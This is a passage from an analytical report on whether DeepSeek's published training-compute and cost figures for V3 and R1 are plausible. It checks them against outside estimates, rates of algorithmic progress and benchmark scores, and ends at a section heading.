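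| R1 | 512 H800s for about 80 hours | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Multiplying the number of chips by the running time gives the GPU-hours in the table. DeepSeek also said it first experimented with a 30-billion-parameter model on A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and scaled up when the results were promising. The table does not include that pilot work.

If these figures are right, Patel and colleagues were wrong about what DeepSeek had left undisclosed. R1 needed a quarter as many chips as V3's pretraining. Creating the supervised data, which they expected to be especially demanding, took about 3% of the GPU-hours. But the disclosure alone can't settle the matter, because a company hiding chips would also publish low figures.

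Peer review adds only a little assurance. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek responded to the reviewers' comments by adding technical details, including the kinds of data it had used. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, called its publication "a very welcome precedent". Reviewers can ask for a missing number and check that it fits the rest of a paper, but they do not normally see the training computers' logs.

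### Testing the estimate against the disclosure

The expanded version of the R1 paper also gives the settings that Epoch had to guess. Each of R1-Zero's 10,400 steps used 32 questions with 16 answers each, or 512 answers. The supplement lists the same 32 and 16 for a smaller 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained in the same way. Here is Epoch's estimate beside the same calculation with R1-Zero's real settings:

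| | Epoch AI's estimate | R1-Zero's published settings |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 |
| Average answer length (tokens) | 4,000 | 4,000 (Epoch's figure) |
| Tokens written | 2.1 trillion | 21 billion |
| Training compute (FLOPs) | 6.1 × 10²³ | 6.3 × 10²¹ |
| FLOPs per second per chip | 343 trillion | 17 trillion |
| GPU-hours | 490,000 | 101,000 |
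| Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | $1 million | $202,000 |

Epoch's token count was about 100 times too high, and its assumed chip speed was about 20 times too high. Because a faster chip needs fewer hours, the second error cancelled most of the first. The resulting cost estimate was about five times too high for R1-Zero and 3.4 times the full $294,000.

If Epoch had used the right batch size but kept its assumption about speed, its estimate would have been further off, at about 5,000 GPU-hours, or $10,000, for a run that DeepSeek says took 101,000 GPU-hours.

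The average answer length is the weakest input in the right-hand column, because DeepSeek shows it only in a chart. It was probably above 4,000 tokens. Answers became much longer after step 8,200, when the team raised the maximum length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. But even if every answer had reached the limit in force at the time, R1-Zero would have generated about 210 billion tokens, a tenth of Epoch's count.

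The chips therefore ran at about 0.9% of the H800's 8-bit peak, or 17 trillion FLOPs per second, compared with 17% in V3's pretraining. With an average length of 8,000 tokens, utilisation would be about 2%. Epoch had argued that reinforcement learning could cost as much as pretraining only if utilisation fell to around 5%, a level it called unrealistic. Utilisation fell well below that, and reinforcement learning still cost far less than pretraining only because the model wrote so few tokens.

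### Why the chips were so slow

The *Nature* supplement describes a system that would leave chips idle at times. Training cycles through writing answers, scoring them and adjusting the parameters. After each phase that uses a model, the software moves that model out of the chips' memory to make room for the next phase.

The longest answers probably caused more delay. DeepSeek's system generated 8,192 answers at a time and used them for 16 training steps, so the 10,400 steps needed 650 rounds of generation. Over 198 hours, that is about 18 minutes per round. With 512 chips, each round had only 16 answers per chip, far too few to keep a chip busy. A round can't finish until its longest answer does. At the 50 tokens per second that Epoch used, an answer of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes and one of 65,536 takes 22, longer than the average round, so DeepSeek must have generated its longest answers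 faster than that. The supplement says the model drafted several tokens ahead and then checked them, partly to shorten the wait for the longest answers.

So 198 hours is a believable duration for the published settings. The timing also rules out the reading that the model wrote 8,192 new answers for every step. Steps averaged about 69 seconds, so an answer of 32,768 tokens would have had to be generated at nearly 500 tokens per second.

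The data-creation row also fits this explanation. DeepSeek kept about 4 billion tokens of reasoning examples, and generating them in 5,000 GPU-hours works out to about 225 tokens per second per chip, compared with an average of about 58 during R1-Zero's training. Generating data in bulk is faster because the chips can start another problem as soon as they finish an answer, and they don't have to stop to update the model.

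Guo and colleagues wrote that R1-Zero went through its training questions 1.6 times in 10,400 steps. At 32 questions per step, that implies about 208,000 questions, but the supplement lists only about 80,000 reasoning questions, which the same number of steps would cover about four times. DeepSeek may have used a larger set for R1-Zero than the one it described, or one of the figures may be wrong. The discrepancy does not affect the token count, which depends on the steps and the batch size.

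These results make outside calculations a much weaker check on R1 than on V3. For V3's pretraining, the speed Nvidia measured on a similar chip was within 20% of DeepSeek's. For R1-Zero, the published settings are consistent with anything from 5,000 GPU-hours, at pretraining speed, to 101,000 or more, depending on how well the software kept the chips busy. DeepSeek could have reported half or twice as many GPU-hours without contradicting anything else in the paper.

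### What the $294,000 leaves out

The largest cost missing from the $294,000 figure is V3's pretraining and context extension, which took 2,783,000 GPU-hours. Adding R1's 147,000 gives 2.93 million GPU-hours, or about $5.9 million at $2 an hour. Reinforcement learning and its data account for 5% of that. A headline that puts R1's cost at $294,000 is as misleading as one that puts it at $5.576 million, the figure for V3, and is much further from the $5.9 million total.

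The table also has no entry for several other kinds of work:

- the pilot experiments on A100s and any unsuccessful attempts
- the smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs and released with it
- the human annotators who rewrote and checked the data

DeepSeek does not say whether R1's 41,000 GPU-hours include training the models that judged helpfulness and harmlessness. Supervised training on the 800,000 examples took too little compute to matter. The examples average 5,355 tokens, so two or three passes come to 9 to 13 billion tokens, or about 2,000 GPU-hours at V3's pretraining speed.

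V3's reported costs leave out an early R1 model, and the later R1 table may not include it either. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says that "an internal DeepSeek-R1 model" generated V3's training examples for mathematics, coding and logic. The 101,000 GPU-hours in the R1 table cover this model if it was R1-Zero, but neither table covers it if it was an earlier prototype.

DeepSeek used V3 to rewrite R1's cold-start examples and to supply part of R1's supervised data, and it used an R1 model to supply V3's reasoning examples. Neither figure therefore gives the cost of producing its model from scratch, even if failed experiments are ignored. The best available total is $5.87 million, the sum of the two tables, and it still leaves out any R1 prototype that came before R1-Zero.

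### Later disclosures

R1's cost appears to have been ordinary for its time. In his January 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that every company was still spending little on reinforcement learning and that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains. DeepSeek's $294,000 falls within that range.

In June 2025 the Chinese company MiniMax released M1, an open reasoning model with about 46 billion active parameters, slightly more than R1. MiniMax reported that M1's reinforcement learning took three weeks on 512 H800s, the same number and type of chips used for R1, and would cost $534,700 to rent. That is about 258,000 GPU-hours, 1.8 times R1's total. MiniMax had no obvious reason to protect DeepSeek's reputation, so its figure mildly supports the idea that a few hundred thousand dollars was enough. But MiniMax was reporting on its own model, and it also benefited from looking efficient.

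R1's 147,000 GPU-hours were about 5.5% of V3's pretraining compute, while DeepSeek's December 2025 report on V3.2 put the post-training budget at more than 10% of pretraining compute. As post-training's share grows, outside checks of a model's total compute become less reliable, because post-training is the stage whose GPU-hours are hardest to estimate from published settings.

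## Inferring V3's training compute from its benchmark scores

DeepSeek's published settings cannot confirm how much text the company used to train V3. The finished model offers another route. Anyone can test V3, and other models give a rough idea of how much compute its level of ability should have taken. Judging a reported compute figure in this way is capability-based verification, and it has four steps:

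1. Choose a reference model whose training compute is known or well estimated.
2. Reduce that compute to allow for algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability, owing to better methods and data.
3. Correct for any difference in capability between the two models.
4. Compare the result with the claim, which for V3 is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs.

Expected compute = reference compute × gap factor ÷ (yearly rate)^(years between the two runs). At a rate of 4x a year, matching a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOPs would take 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs a year later. The gap factor is above 1 if the newer model is better than the reference and below 1 if it is worse.

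### The comparison with Llama

DeepSeek's figure looks least plausible when compared with Meta's Llama models. Meta reports how it trains them, so outsiders know their compute better than that of any closed American model. Llama 3 70B, released in April 2024, uses all 70 billion of its parameters for every token. According to Epoch AI, it and its later versions took about twice as much compute to train as V3 but score well below it on benchmarks.

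The gap with Llama 3.1 405B is larger. That model took eleven times V3's GPU-hours, and the usual formula gives the same ratio in FLOPs. For Llama, 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens is about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. Meta released it in July 2024, five months before V3. Willison quoted a comment that V3 "looks to be a stronger model" and that this level of capability was thought to need clusters closer to 16,000 GPUs.

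If V3 and Llama 3.1 405B are equally capable, the compute needed to reach that level fell elevenfold in five months. That is a rate of about 300x a year, far above any serious estimate of progress. Even if the two training runs were a full year apart, the rate would be 11x a year. If progress were 4x a year, matching Llama 3.1 405B in December 2024 would have taken about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, six times what DeepSeek reported.

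Epoch AI answered that Llama 3 70B lacks many of V3's design changes, so it gets less capability out of each FLOP. One change is V3's mixture-of-experts design, which lets it hold more parameters than Llama 3.1 405B while doing far less arithmetic per token. Another is its attention method, which keeps a compressed record of earlier tokens. DeepSeek's tests of this method for its previous model, V2, showed clear gains over other developers' memory-saving methods, though Epoch was unsure how far to trust those results. Epoch also suspected that DeepSeek had better training data than Meta, but had less evidence for this.

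Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, also credited V3's efficiency to its attention method, its mixture of experts, and its mix of 8-bit and higher-precision arithmetic. He argued that these techniques work best in large models, so small experiments would understate their benefit. His own team tested techniques on a language model with about 165 million parameters, and three that help at any size together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. The team lacked the resources to test a mixture of experts. His account of V3 therefore rests on published descriptions and the disputed comparison with Llama.

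A more basic problem with the sceptics' argument is that it treats Meta's methods as typical of mid-2024. Laboratories differ in skill, and if Meta was behind, a better laboratory could have beaten Llama with far less compute even if nobody's methods had improved in the meantime. The Llama comparison shows that V3 was much more efficient than Meta's models, which DeepSeek also claimed, but it can't show whether the claimed efficiency was beyond what was possible at the time.

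### Amodei's on-trend argument

Amodei compared V3 with his own company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which were closer to the frontier than Llama. His argument had three steps:

- A 2020 paper from his former team at OpenAI had put algorithmic progress at about 1.68x a year. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given capability was now falling by about 4x a year.
- Anthropic had trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier, so a model of equal quality should now cost 3 to 4 times less.
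- V3 was worse than Sonnet and GPT-4o by about 2x on the scaling curve, meaning that a developer could have matched V3 with half the spending. He called this figure generous to DeepSeek. Together the two factors make a saving of about 8x "totally normal".

Dario Amodei concluded that V3 was "on-trend at best and probably not even that". His conclusion holds if Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost less than about $45 million to train, eight times V3's reported cost. He did not give Sonnet's exact cost.

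Patel and colleagues made a similar argument. They noted that V3 had beaten a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, and they estimated algorithmic progress at 4x a year. They also credited Amodei with an estimate of 10x, but his essay gives about 4x. He mentions 10x only for rare single improvements and for the drop in price from GPT-4 to Sonnet.

Amodei's gap of 2x is the weakest step. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and a better version under the same name in October. According to *Anthropic CEO* (2025), a community article on Hugging Face, the Sonnet he described as better than V3 at tasks such as coding was the October version. If so, he combined the age of the June version with the abilities of the October one.

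The size of this problem depends on how far apart the two versions were, which can be estimated using *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, end of 2025). The study places 179 models on one scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, so a model is predicted to score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. The study fits C, D and α to 1,324 real scores. The fitted capabilities are 1.60 for GPT-4, 1.81 for the June Sonnet, 1.97 for the October Sonnet and 2.65 for GPT-5.

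Ho and colleagues also estimated that doubling a model's training compute, with the same methods and data, adds about 0.12 to its capability. The 0.16 gap between the two Sonnets therefore corresponds to about 2.6 times the compute, more than the 2x gap that Amodei allowed between Sonnet and V3. If his 2x referred to the October version, V3 was slightly better than the June one, and the expected saving falls from 8x to between 2x and 3x. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 would then be expected to cost $10 million to $13 million, about twice what DeepSeek reported.

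That would make V3 better than trend, contrary to what Amodei wrote. But a twofold difference is no reason to suspect a false report, because it is well within the uncertainty of his guess that costs fall 4x a year. It would disappear if they were falling 8x a year.

### Working backwards from GPT-4

GPT-4 is a common reference point for the full calculation. OpenAI has never published its training compute, but outside estimates put it at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, about 2.25 years before DeepSeek trained V3. The table shows the compute that the method implies for V3 at four rates of progress:

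| Rate of progress | Reduction over 2.25 years | FLOPs to match GPT-4 | FLOPs to match the June 2024 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.68x a year | 3.2x | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 3x a year | 12x | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 5.9 × 10²⁴ |
| 4x a year | 23x | 8.8 × 10²³ | 3.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 10x a year | 178x | 1.1 × 10²³ | 3.9 × 10²³ |

The third column omits the capability correction, and the fourth applies it. V3 was better than GPT-4, and the first readers of its report thought it comparable to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the scale from Ho and colleagues, the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 0.21 higher than GPT-4, which corresponds to about 3.5 times as much compute.

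DeepSeek's figure of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs falls inside the range in both columns, but each range spans a factor of about 55. The estimate in the 4x row of the last column is within 10% of that figure, mostly by luck. Changing the rate from 4x to 3x nearly doubles the estimate, and nobody knows the rate that precisely.

The same numbers can be turned round to ask how fast methods must have improved for the claim to be true. The answer depends on how capable V3 is:

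| If V3 was as capable as | Capability | Rate of progress the claim requires |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 2.2x a year |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 3.5x a year |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 3.9x a year |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 5.9x a year |

None of these rates is surprising, so V3's capability gives no reason to reject the claim. But if DeepSeek had actually trained V3 on three times the reported text, the rate required for V3 to match the June Sonnet would fall from 3.9x to 2.4x a year. That is just as believable, so the method cannot distinguish the two cases.

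Inferring compute from benchmark scores can catch a report only if it is too low for the model's capability. Developers can waste compute, so a score can suggest the minimum a model needed but not how much its developer used. If DeepSeek had used ten times the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs it reported, V3 would look inefficient, but the reported compute would still be enough for a good laboratory to have trained it.

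If 10x is the fastest believable rate, a model like the June Sonnet would take at least about 3.9 × 10²³ FLOPs to train. At V3's training speed, that is about 320,000 GPU-hours, or $640,000. V3's scores would have been inconsistent with DeepSeek's cost claim only if the claim had been less than an eighth as large. The method could have exposed a claim that V3 cost $100,000 to train, but not a claim of $5 million when the true cost was $15 million.

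A more recent reference model would narrow the range, because errors in the rate compound over time. Doubling the rate changes the answer by a factor of 4.8 over 2.25 years, but by only 1.4 over six months. The models closest to V3 in age and ability were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but their developers did not disclose their training compute. Meta published figures for Llama, but using Llama as the reference gives the misleading answer described above.

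### Newer estimates of algorithmic progress

By the end of 2025 researchers had much more data on algorithmic progress, and most of their estimates were higher than those people had used to judge V3. A 2024 study, also led by Anson Ho, had found that the pretraining compute needed for a given capability fell by about 3x a year between 2012 and 2023. The table sets it beside three newer estimates and the compute that each implies for a model as capable as the June 2024 Sonnet, using the GPT-4 calculation above:

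| Estimate | Central rate | Range | Implied FLOPs for V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 study | 3x a year | 1.5x to 64x | 5.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Ho and colleagues | 6x a year | 1x to 50x | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Epoch AI's later best guess | 10x a year | 2x to 50x | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| MIRI | 20x a year | 2x to 200x | 8.2 × 10²² |

To calculate their rate, Ho and colleagues first estimated the effect of compute alone by comparing models that a developer had trained with the same methods and data but different amounts of compute. They had enough data for only three such families, all Llama models. They then subtracted the effect of compute from the improvement in frontier models and attributed the rest to better methods and data. The rest was about 0.3 capability units a year, the same gain as a sixfold increase in compute.

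The result depends heavily on which model family is used in the first step. The Llama 2 family gives a rate of 4x a year, and the Llama 3.1 family gives 20x, because extra compute improved capability less in that family. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference and were more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used a simpler method. For each of several capability levels, it tracked the least compute any model had needed to reach that level. It then fitted a line to measure how fast that minimum fell. The weighted average of the lines was about 60x a year, and the median was 16x. After considering other evidence, MIRI settled on 20x.

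MIRI measured catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls once some developer has reached it. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers know the goal is possible and can train on text that existing models have written. It is the right kind of progress for judging V3, since OpenAI and Anthropic had already reached similar levels. But MIRI's data cover 2023 to 2025 and include reasoning models, and V3 is not one. Applying 60x a year to the whole period since GPT-4 would imply that V3 needed only 7 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or about $11,000 worth of computing. That is implausibly low, so the 2023–2025 rate can't simply be applied back to 2022.

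The full text of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives rates for individual capability levels that range from about 2x to about 30,000x a year. A commenter argued that Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 were driving the result, because their developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Removing both models lowered the average only to 44x and left the median at 16x, and the commenter withdrew the claim. He still thought the estimate was too high, partly because developers increasingly tune models to the benchmarks.

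MIRI's estimate is also a flawed test of DeepSeek's claims because it relies partly on DeepSeek's own figures. The lines for three capability levels begin on 24 December 2024 or 20 January 2025, so they almost certainly start with V3 and R1. MIRI also lists a later DeepSeek model, V3.2-Exp, among the most efficient at its level. The compute estimates for these models depend on what DeepSeek reported. If the company understated V3's compute, the lines starting with V3 would begin too low and understate the rate of progress. A test of DeepSeek's claims should use a rate calculated without its models.

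Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviewed these and other estimates and gave a best guess of 10x a year, with 80% confidence that the rate is between 2x and 50x. The estimate counts all stages of training, including the reinforcement learning that became common after V3. Over 2.25 years, that range puts the compute for a model like the June Sonnet between 10²² and 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, about a 1,400-fold difference. The better data therefore show that the test is weaker than it looked in January 2025. At Epoch's best guess, V3 would have needed about an eighth of the compute that DeepSeek reported, so the reported figure looks high, if anything.

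The review also questioned what the rates measure. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, came almost six years before V3, so a rate of 10x a year would make V3 about a million times more efficient. The two designs don't look different enough for that. Epoch AI offered two explanations:

- **Better data.** Developers now filter their training text heavily and add text written by other models. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the ability of the model it learned from while needing 3% of that model's training compute.
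- **Gains that grow with scale.** In one set of experiments, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOPs and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A developer that trains larger models gains more from the same invention, which looks like continuing progress.

The first explanation matters most for V3. If much of the progress comes from data, whether 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs was enough depends largely on how good DeepSeek's data were. DeepSeek published V3's design in detail but, as Willison noticed when the paper came out, described its 14.8 trillion tokens only as "high-quality and diverse".

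### Where independent tests place V3

The estimate also depends on how capable V3 is, and in December 2024 the main evidence for that was benchmark scores that DeepSeek itself had published. Developers choose which tests to report, and Epoch AI warned of the resulting publication bias when it compared R1 with OpenAI's o1.

Epoch AI now maintains an independent measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies Ho and colleagues' method to newer data. The index combines results from many benchmarks, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same ones. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, the scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

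Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3 (Mar 2025)* gives V3 a score of 136, above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but that score is for an update released in March 2025, three months after the original. The update used the same base model with improved post-training, so the December model, the one in DeepSeek's cost table, would probably score lower.

The score of 136 is still useful as an upper limit. Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on the index. On Ho and colleagues' scale, they are 0.84 apart if the index uses the June Sonnet and 0.68 if it uses the October one. Converting 136 with these distances gives 2.06 to 2.17, about level with GPT-4.5 or the reasoning model o1-mini. At that level, DeepSeek's claim would require progress of 8x to 10x a year since GPT-4, compared with 3.9x if V3 only matched the June Sonnet. Progress of 10x a year would have looked fast in January 2025, but it is in the middle of the newer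 estimates.

The update also shows how loosely scores and compute are connected, because both versions used the same pretraining compute. If V3 had been at the level of the June Sonnet in December, the rise to 2.06 would have corresponded to a 4.5-fold increase in compute, but DeepSeek reached that score with only more post-training.

Models with the same overall score can also have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that their scale predicts most benchmark scores fairly well and tracks the length of the software tasks models can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. But Claude models do better than the scale predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, and worse on a test of locating photographs. Amodei similarly wrote that V3 came close to American models on some important tasks while Sonnet stayed well ahead in real-world coding. A comparison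 based on coding would therefore put V3 further behind Sonnet and make DeepSeek's compute figure easier to believe, while one based on mathematics might do the opposite.

If benchmark questions appear in a model's training text, the model can score well by remembering the answers, with no extra compute. Such contamination would make the method overestimate V3's training compute and could cast doubt on an honest report. Overstating V3's capability by only 0.12, less than the gap between the two Sonnets, doubles the compute estimate.

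Contamination also inflates estimates of algorithmic progress, because newer models have had more chance to learn the tests. Epoch AI thought that tuning to benchmarks probably makes progress look slightly faster than it is. If the estimated rate is too high, the method underestimates the compute V3 needed, so a reported figure that is too low is more likely to look plausible. The two errors have opposite effects on the compute estimate, but nobody has measured either for V3, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

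Newly written test questions can remove part of the problem. V3's files have not changed since DeepSeek published them in December 2024, so the model cannot have been trained on questions written after that. Testing GPT-4 on the same questions would give a cleaner measure of the gap between the two models, but the rate of progress would remain the larger source of error.

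## How reinforcement learning and other models' outputs raise scores cheaply

Estimating training compute from a benchmark score only makes sense if the score depends mainly on that compute. DeepSeek's own models are a good test of this, because the company built both V3 and R1 on V3-Base, and R1's extra 147,000 GPU-hours added only about 5% to V3's total. R1 scored far above V3 on some benchmarks and about the same on others.

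### One base model, two sets of scores

DeepSeek published both models' scores in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*:

| Benchmark | What it tests | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics for high-school students | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces | Programming contests (rating) | 1134 | 2029 |
| LiveCodeBench | Recent programming-contest problems | 36.2% | 65.9% |
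| GPQA Diamond | Doctoral-level science, multiple choice | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder academic questions, multiple choice | 75.9% | 84.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| MMLU | 57 academic subjects, multiple choice | 88.5% | 90.8% |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts, no options given | 24.9% | 30.1% |
| Chinese SimpleQA | The same in Chinese | 68.0% | 63.7% |

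The Codeforces ratings put V3 ahead of about 59% of human competitors and R1 ahead of about 96%.

Amodei used invented numbers to illustrate what such gains usually cost. A $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%, so each 20-point gain takes ten times the budget. On that curve, R1's gain of 29.7 points on LiveCodeBench would take about 30 times V3's budget, and its gain of 7.2 points on SWE-bench Verified a little over twice. The 5% more compute that DeepSeek added would raise scores by less than half a point. Real curves differ, but pretraining alone would not plausibly turn 5% more compute into 30 points. An estimate of R1's compute based on its contest scores and a reference model without reasoning training would therefore be many times too high, and would make an honest report look false.

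The table probably understates the effect, because V3 had already learned from an internal R1 model's solutions. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes a test of such data on DeepSeek's previous model, V2.5. The model's score rose from 74.6% to 83.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and from 31.1% to 37.4% on LiveCodeBench. Its answers to the mathematics problems also became twice as long.

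In the comparisons people made in December 2024, V3 scored 39.2% on AIME, against 23.3% for Llama 3.1 405B, 16.0% for the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 9.3% for GPT-4o. Part of that lead came from training on R1's outputs, which added very little to the cost of V3's post-training. Mathematics scores were therefore a poor basis for judging V3's pretraining compute even before R1 came out.

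### Longer answers and new questions

R1 also uses more computation for each answer, which a training total doesn't include. DeepSeek tested it on 366 problems from 2024 mathematics competitions. R1 used an average of 8,793 thinking tokens per problem and solved 61.8% of them, while GPT-4o averaged 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens on the easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest.

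Length alone doesn't explain the difference. When DeepSeek had GPT-4o answer each AIME question 64 times and took the most common answer, its score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%. The 64 attempts were independent, so GPT-4o could not notice a mistake in one and correct it in the next. Reinforcement learning trained R1 to notice and correct mistakes within a single answer. During R1-Zero's training, words that DeepSeek's experts had listed as signs of reflection, such as "wait" and "mistake", became five to seven times as frequent.

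Memorisation does not explain the gap between R1 and V3 either. DeepSeek ran both models on AIME 2025, an exam held after it had trained them. V3 averaged 3.3 correct answers out of 15 and R1 averaged 11.3, a wider relative gap than on the 2024 exam. V3's drop from 39% in 2024 to 22% in 2025 could mean that its pretraining text contained some of the 2024 problems or that the 2025 exam was harder for it, but fifteen questions are too few to tell. DeepSeek had removed about six million mathematics texts from the pretraining data because they shared a ten-word sequence with a test question or solution, but it acknowledged that this filter misses paraphrases.

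### Why knowledge scores moved less

Percentage-point gains are misleading when a score is near its ceiling, as V3's was on MMLU, so comparing errors is fairer. R1 made two-thirds fewer errors than V3 on AIME, 30% fewer on GPQA, 20% fewer on MMLU and only 7% fewer on SimpleQA. V3 had 75 points of room to improve on SimpleQA, so a ceiling can't explain the small gain there.

The likely reason is that this kind of training selects among answers the model can already produce some of the time. V3-Base could produce many of them, and R1-Zero solved about 55% of the hardest problems in the MATH dataset when its training began and about 90% by the end. DeepSeek explained that the pretraining text contained a lot of worked mathematics and code, so the base model could propose plausible solutions and reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. Most of the skill therefore came from pretraining.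 Checking answers cannot supply a fact the model never learned, such as the birthplace of a minor politician.

Thinking for longer seems to help a model recall facts it has already learned. SimpleQA scores rose from 20.1% for V3-Base to 30.3% for R1-Zero, although R1-Zero's reinforcement learning covered only mathematics, code, science and logic. On Chinese SimpleQA, R1 scored 4.3 points below V3. Some of that gap may come from refusals, which earn no credit, since R1's last training stage also rewarded harmless answers. Some may also be noise, because DeepSeek's two papers give V3 different scores on that test, 64.8% and 68.0%, and R1 is only 1.1 points below the lower one.

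Multiple-choice tests of knowledge fall in between, because a model can reason its way to the listed answer by elimination. On MMLU-Pro, R1 gained 16 points over V3 in engineering and almost 12 in law, but under 3 in biology, where V3 was already at 88%. DeepSeek's team wrote that the gains outside the sciences surprised them. Practice with the format may have helped on GPQA. R1-Zero's training set included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, mostly in chemistry, biology and physics, the subjects GPQA covers. R1-Zero scored 75.8% on GPQA, higher than R1.

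### Could a recall test measure pretraining instead?

If reinforcement learning barely changes factual recall, a test like SimpleQA might be a better measure of pretraining compute. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini fits this idea. It scored 63.6% on AIME, far above V3, but only 7.0% on SimpleQA.

For some other models, training compute is a poor guide to SimpleQA scores. Qwen2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, uses all 72 billion of its parameters for every token, and DeepSeek noted that Alibaba had trained it on 18 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, more than twice V3's figure. Yet Qwen2.5 72B scored 9.1% on SimpleQA and 48.4% on the Chinese version, while V3 scored 24.9% and 64.8%. Total size probably matters, since V3 has about nine times as many parameters to store facts in. The mix of languages matters too. DeepSeek said V3 scored lower than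 GPT-4o on SimpleQA partly because it had devoted more of the training tokens to Chinese.

On SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, V3-Base scored 20.1% before any post-training. The finished Llama 3.1 405B scored 17.1%, though its pretraining used about eleven times as much compute. The gap is small and the two tests may not have been run under identical conditions, but the scores suggest that V3 did get more out of each FLOP than Llama, and that R1's outputs don't account for all of V3's advantage.

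### Amodei's crossover point

Amodei argued that R1 was cheap because developers had only just begun to scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and at the start of a scaling curve a tenfold increase in spending adds very little in absolute terms. Any company with a strong pretrained model could therefore make a good reasoning model. He called this a "crossover point" and expected it to end quickly, because companies were already working to raise spending on this stage to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. He found R1 much less interesting as engineering than V3.

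If his argument is right, the break in the link between scores and compute in early 2025 was temporary. Once every developer spends heavily on reinforcement learning, the next gain would cost as much as a gain from pretraining used to. Scores should then track total compute across both stages again, which would make them useful for checking how much compute a developer used.

Amodei's point about cheap gains has held up, as MiniMax's half-million-dollar reinforcement learning for M1 suggests. DeepSeek's failures with smaller models also support his condition that a company needs a strong base model. The supplement to DeepSeek's *Nature* paper describes early attempts at reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and both began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Models with 32 billion,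 230 billion and 671 billion parameters did improve.

Another DeepSeek experiment makes the threshold less clear. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen2-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialised in mathematics, scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary tuned version. A small model can evidently benefit if its pretraining suited the task, so the quality and subject of the pretraining text matter as well as the amount of compute.

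It is less clear whether the cheap period has ended. DeepSeek said in December 2025 that V3.2's post-training used more than 10% of its pretraining compute. If pretraining took about as many GPU-hours as V3's, post-training took at least 266,000, or $530,000, which is 1.8 times R1's total and close to MiniMax's figure for M1. Spending on this stage therefore grew, but these amounts are hundreds of times smaller than Amodei predicted. DeepSeek gave only a minimum, and both companies had limited access to chips. Amodei's forecast applied most of all to American laboratories, which generally don't publish GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't tell how much a given gain in reasoning now costs at the frontier.

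Amodei assumed that each company would have to pay for its own reinforcement learning, but a company that can train on another model's answers can skip much of it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, pointed this out in January 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). Clark thought the most surprising thing about R1 was that only about 800,000 good samples of reasoning could turn other models into reasoners. Because R1 was open to everyone, he expected people to collect such samples from it. People had downloaded the model 10.9 million times by September 2025, according to Scientific American.

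### Distillation in DeepSeek's own experiments

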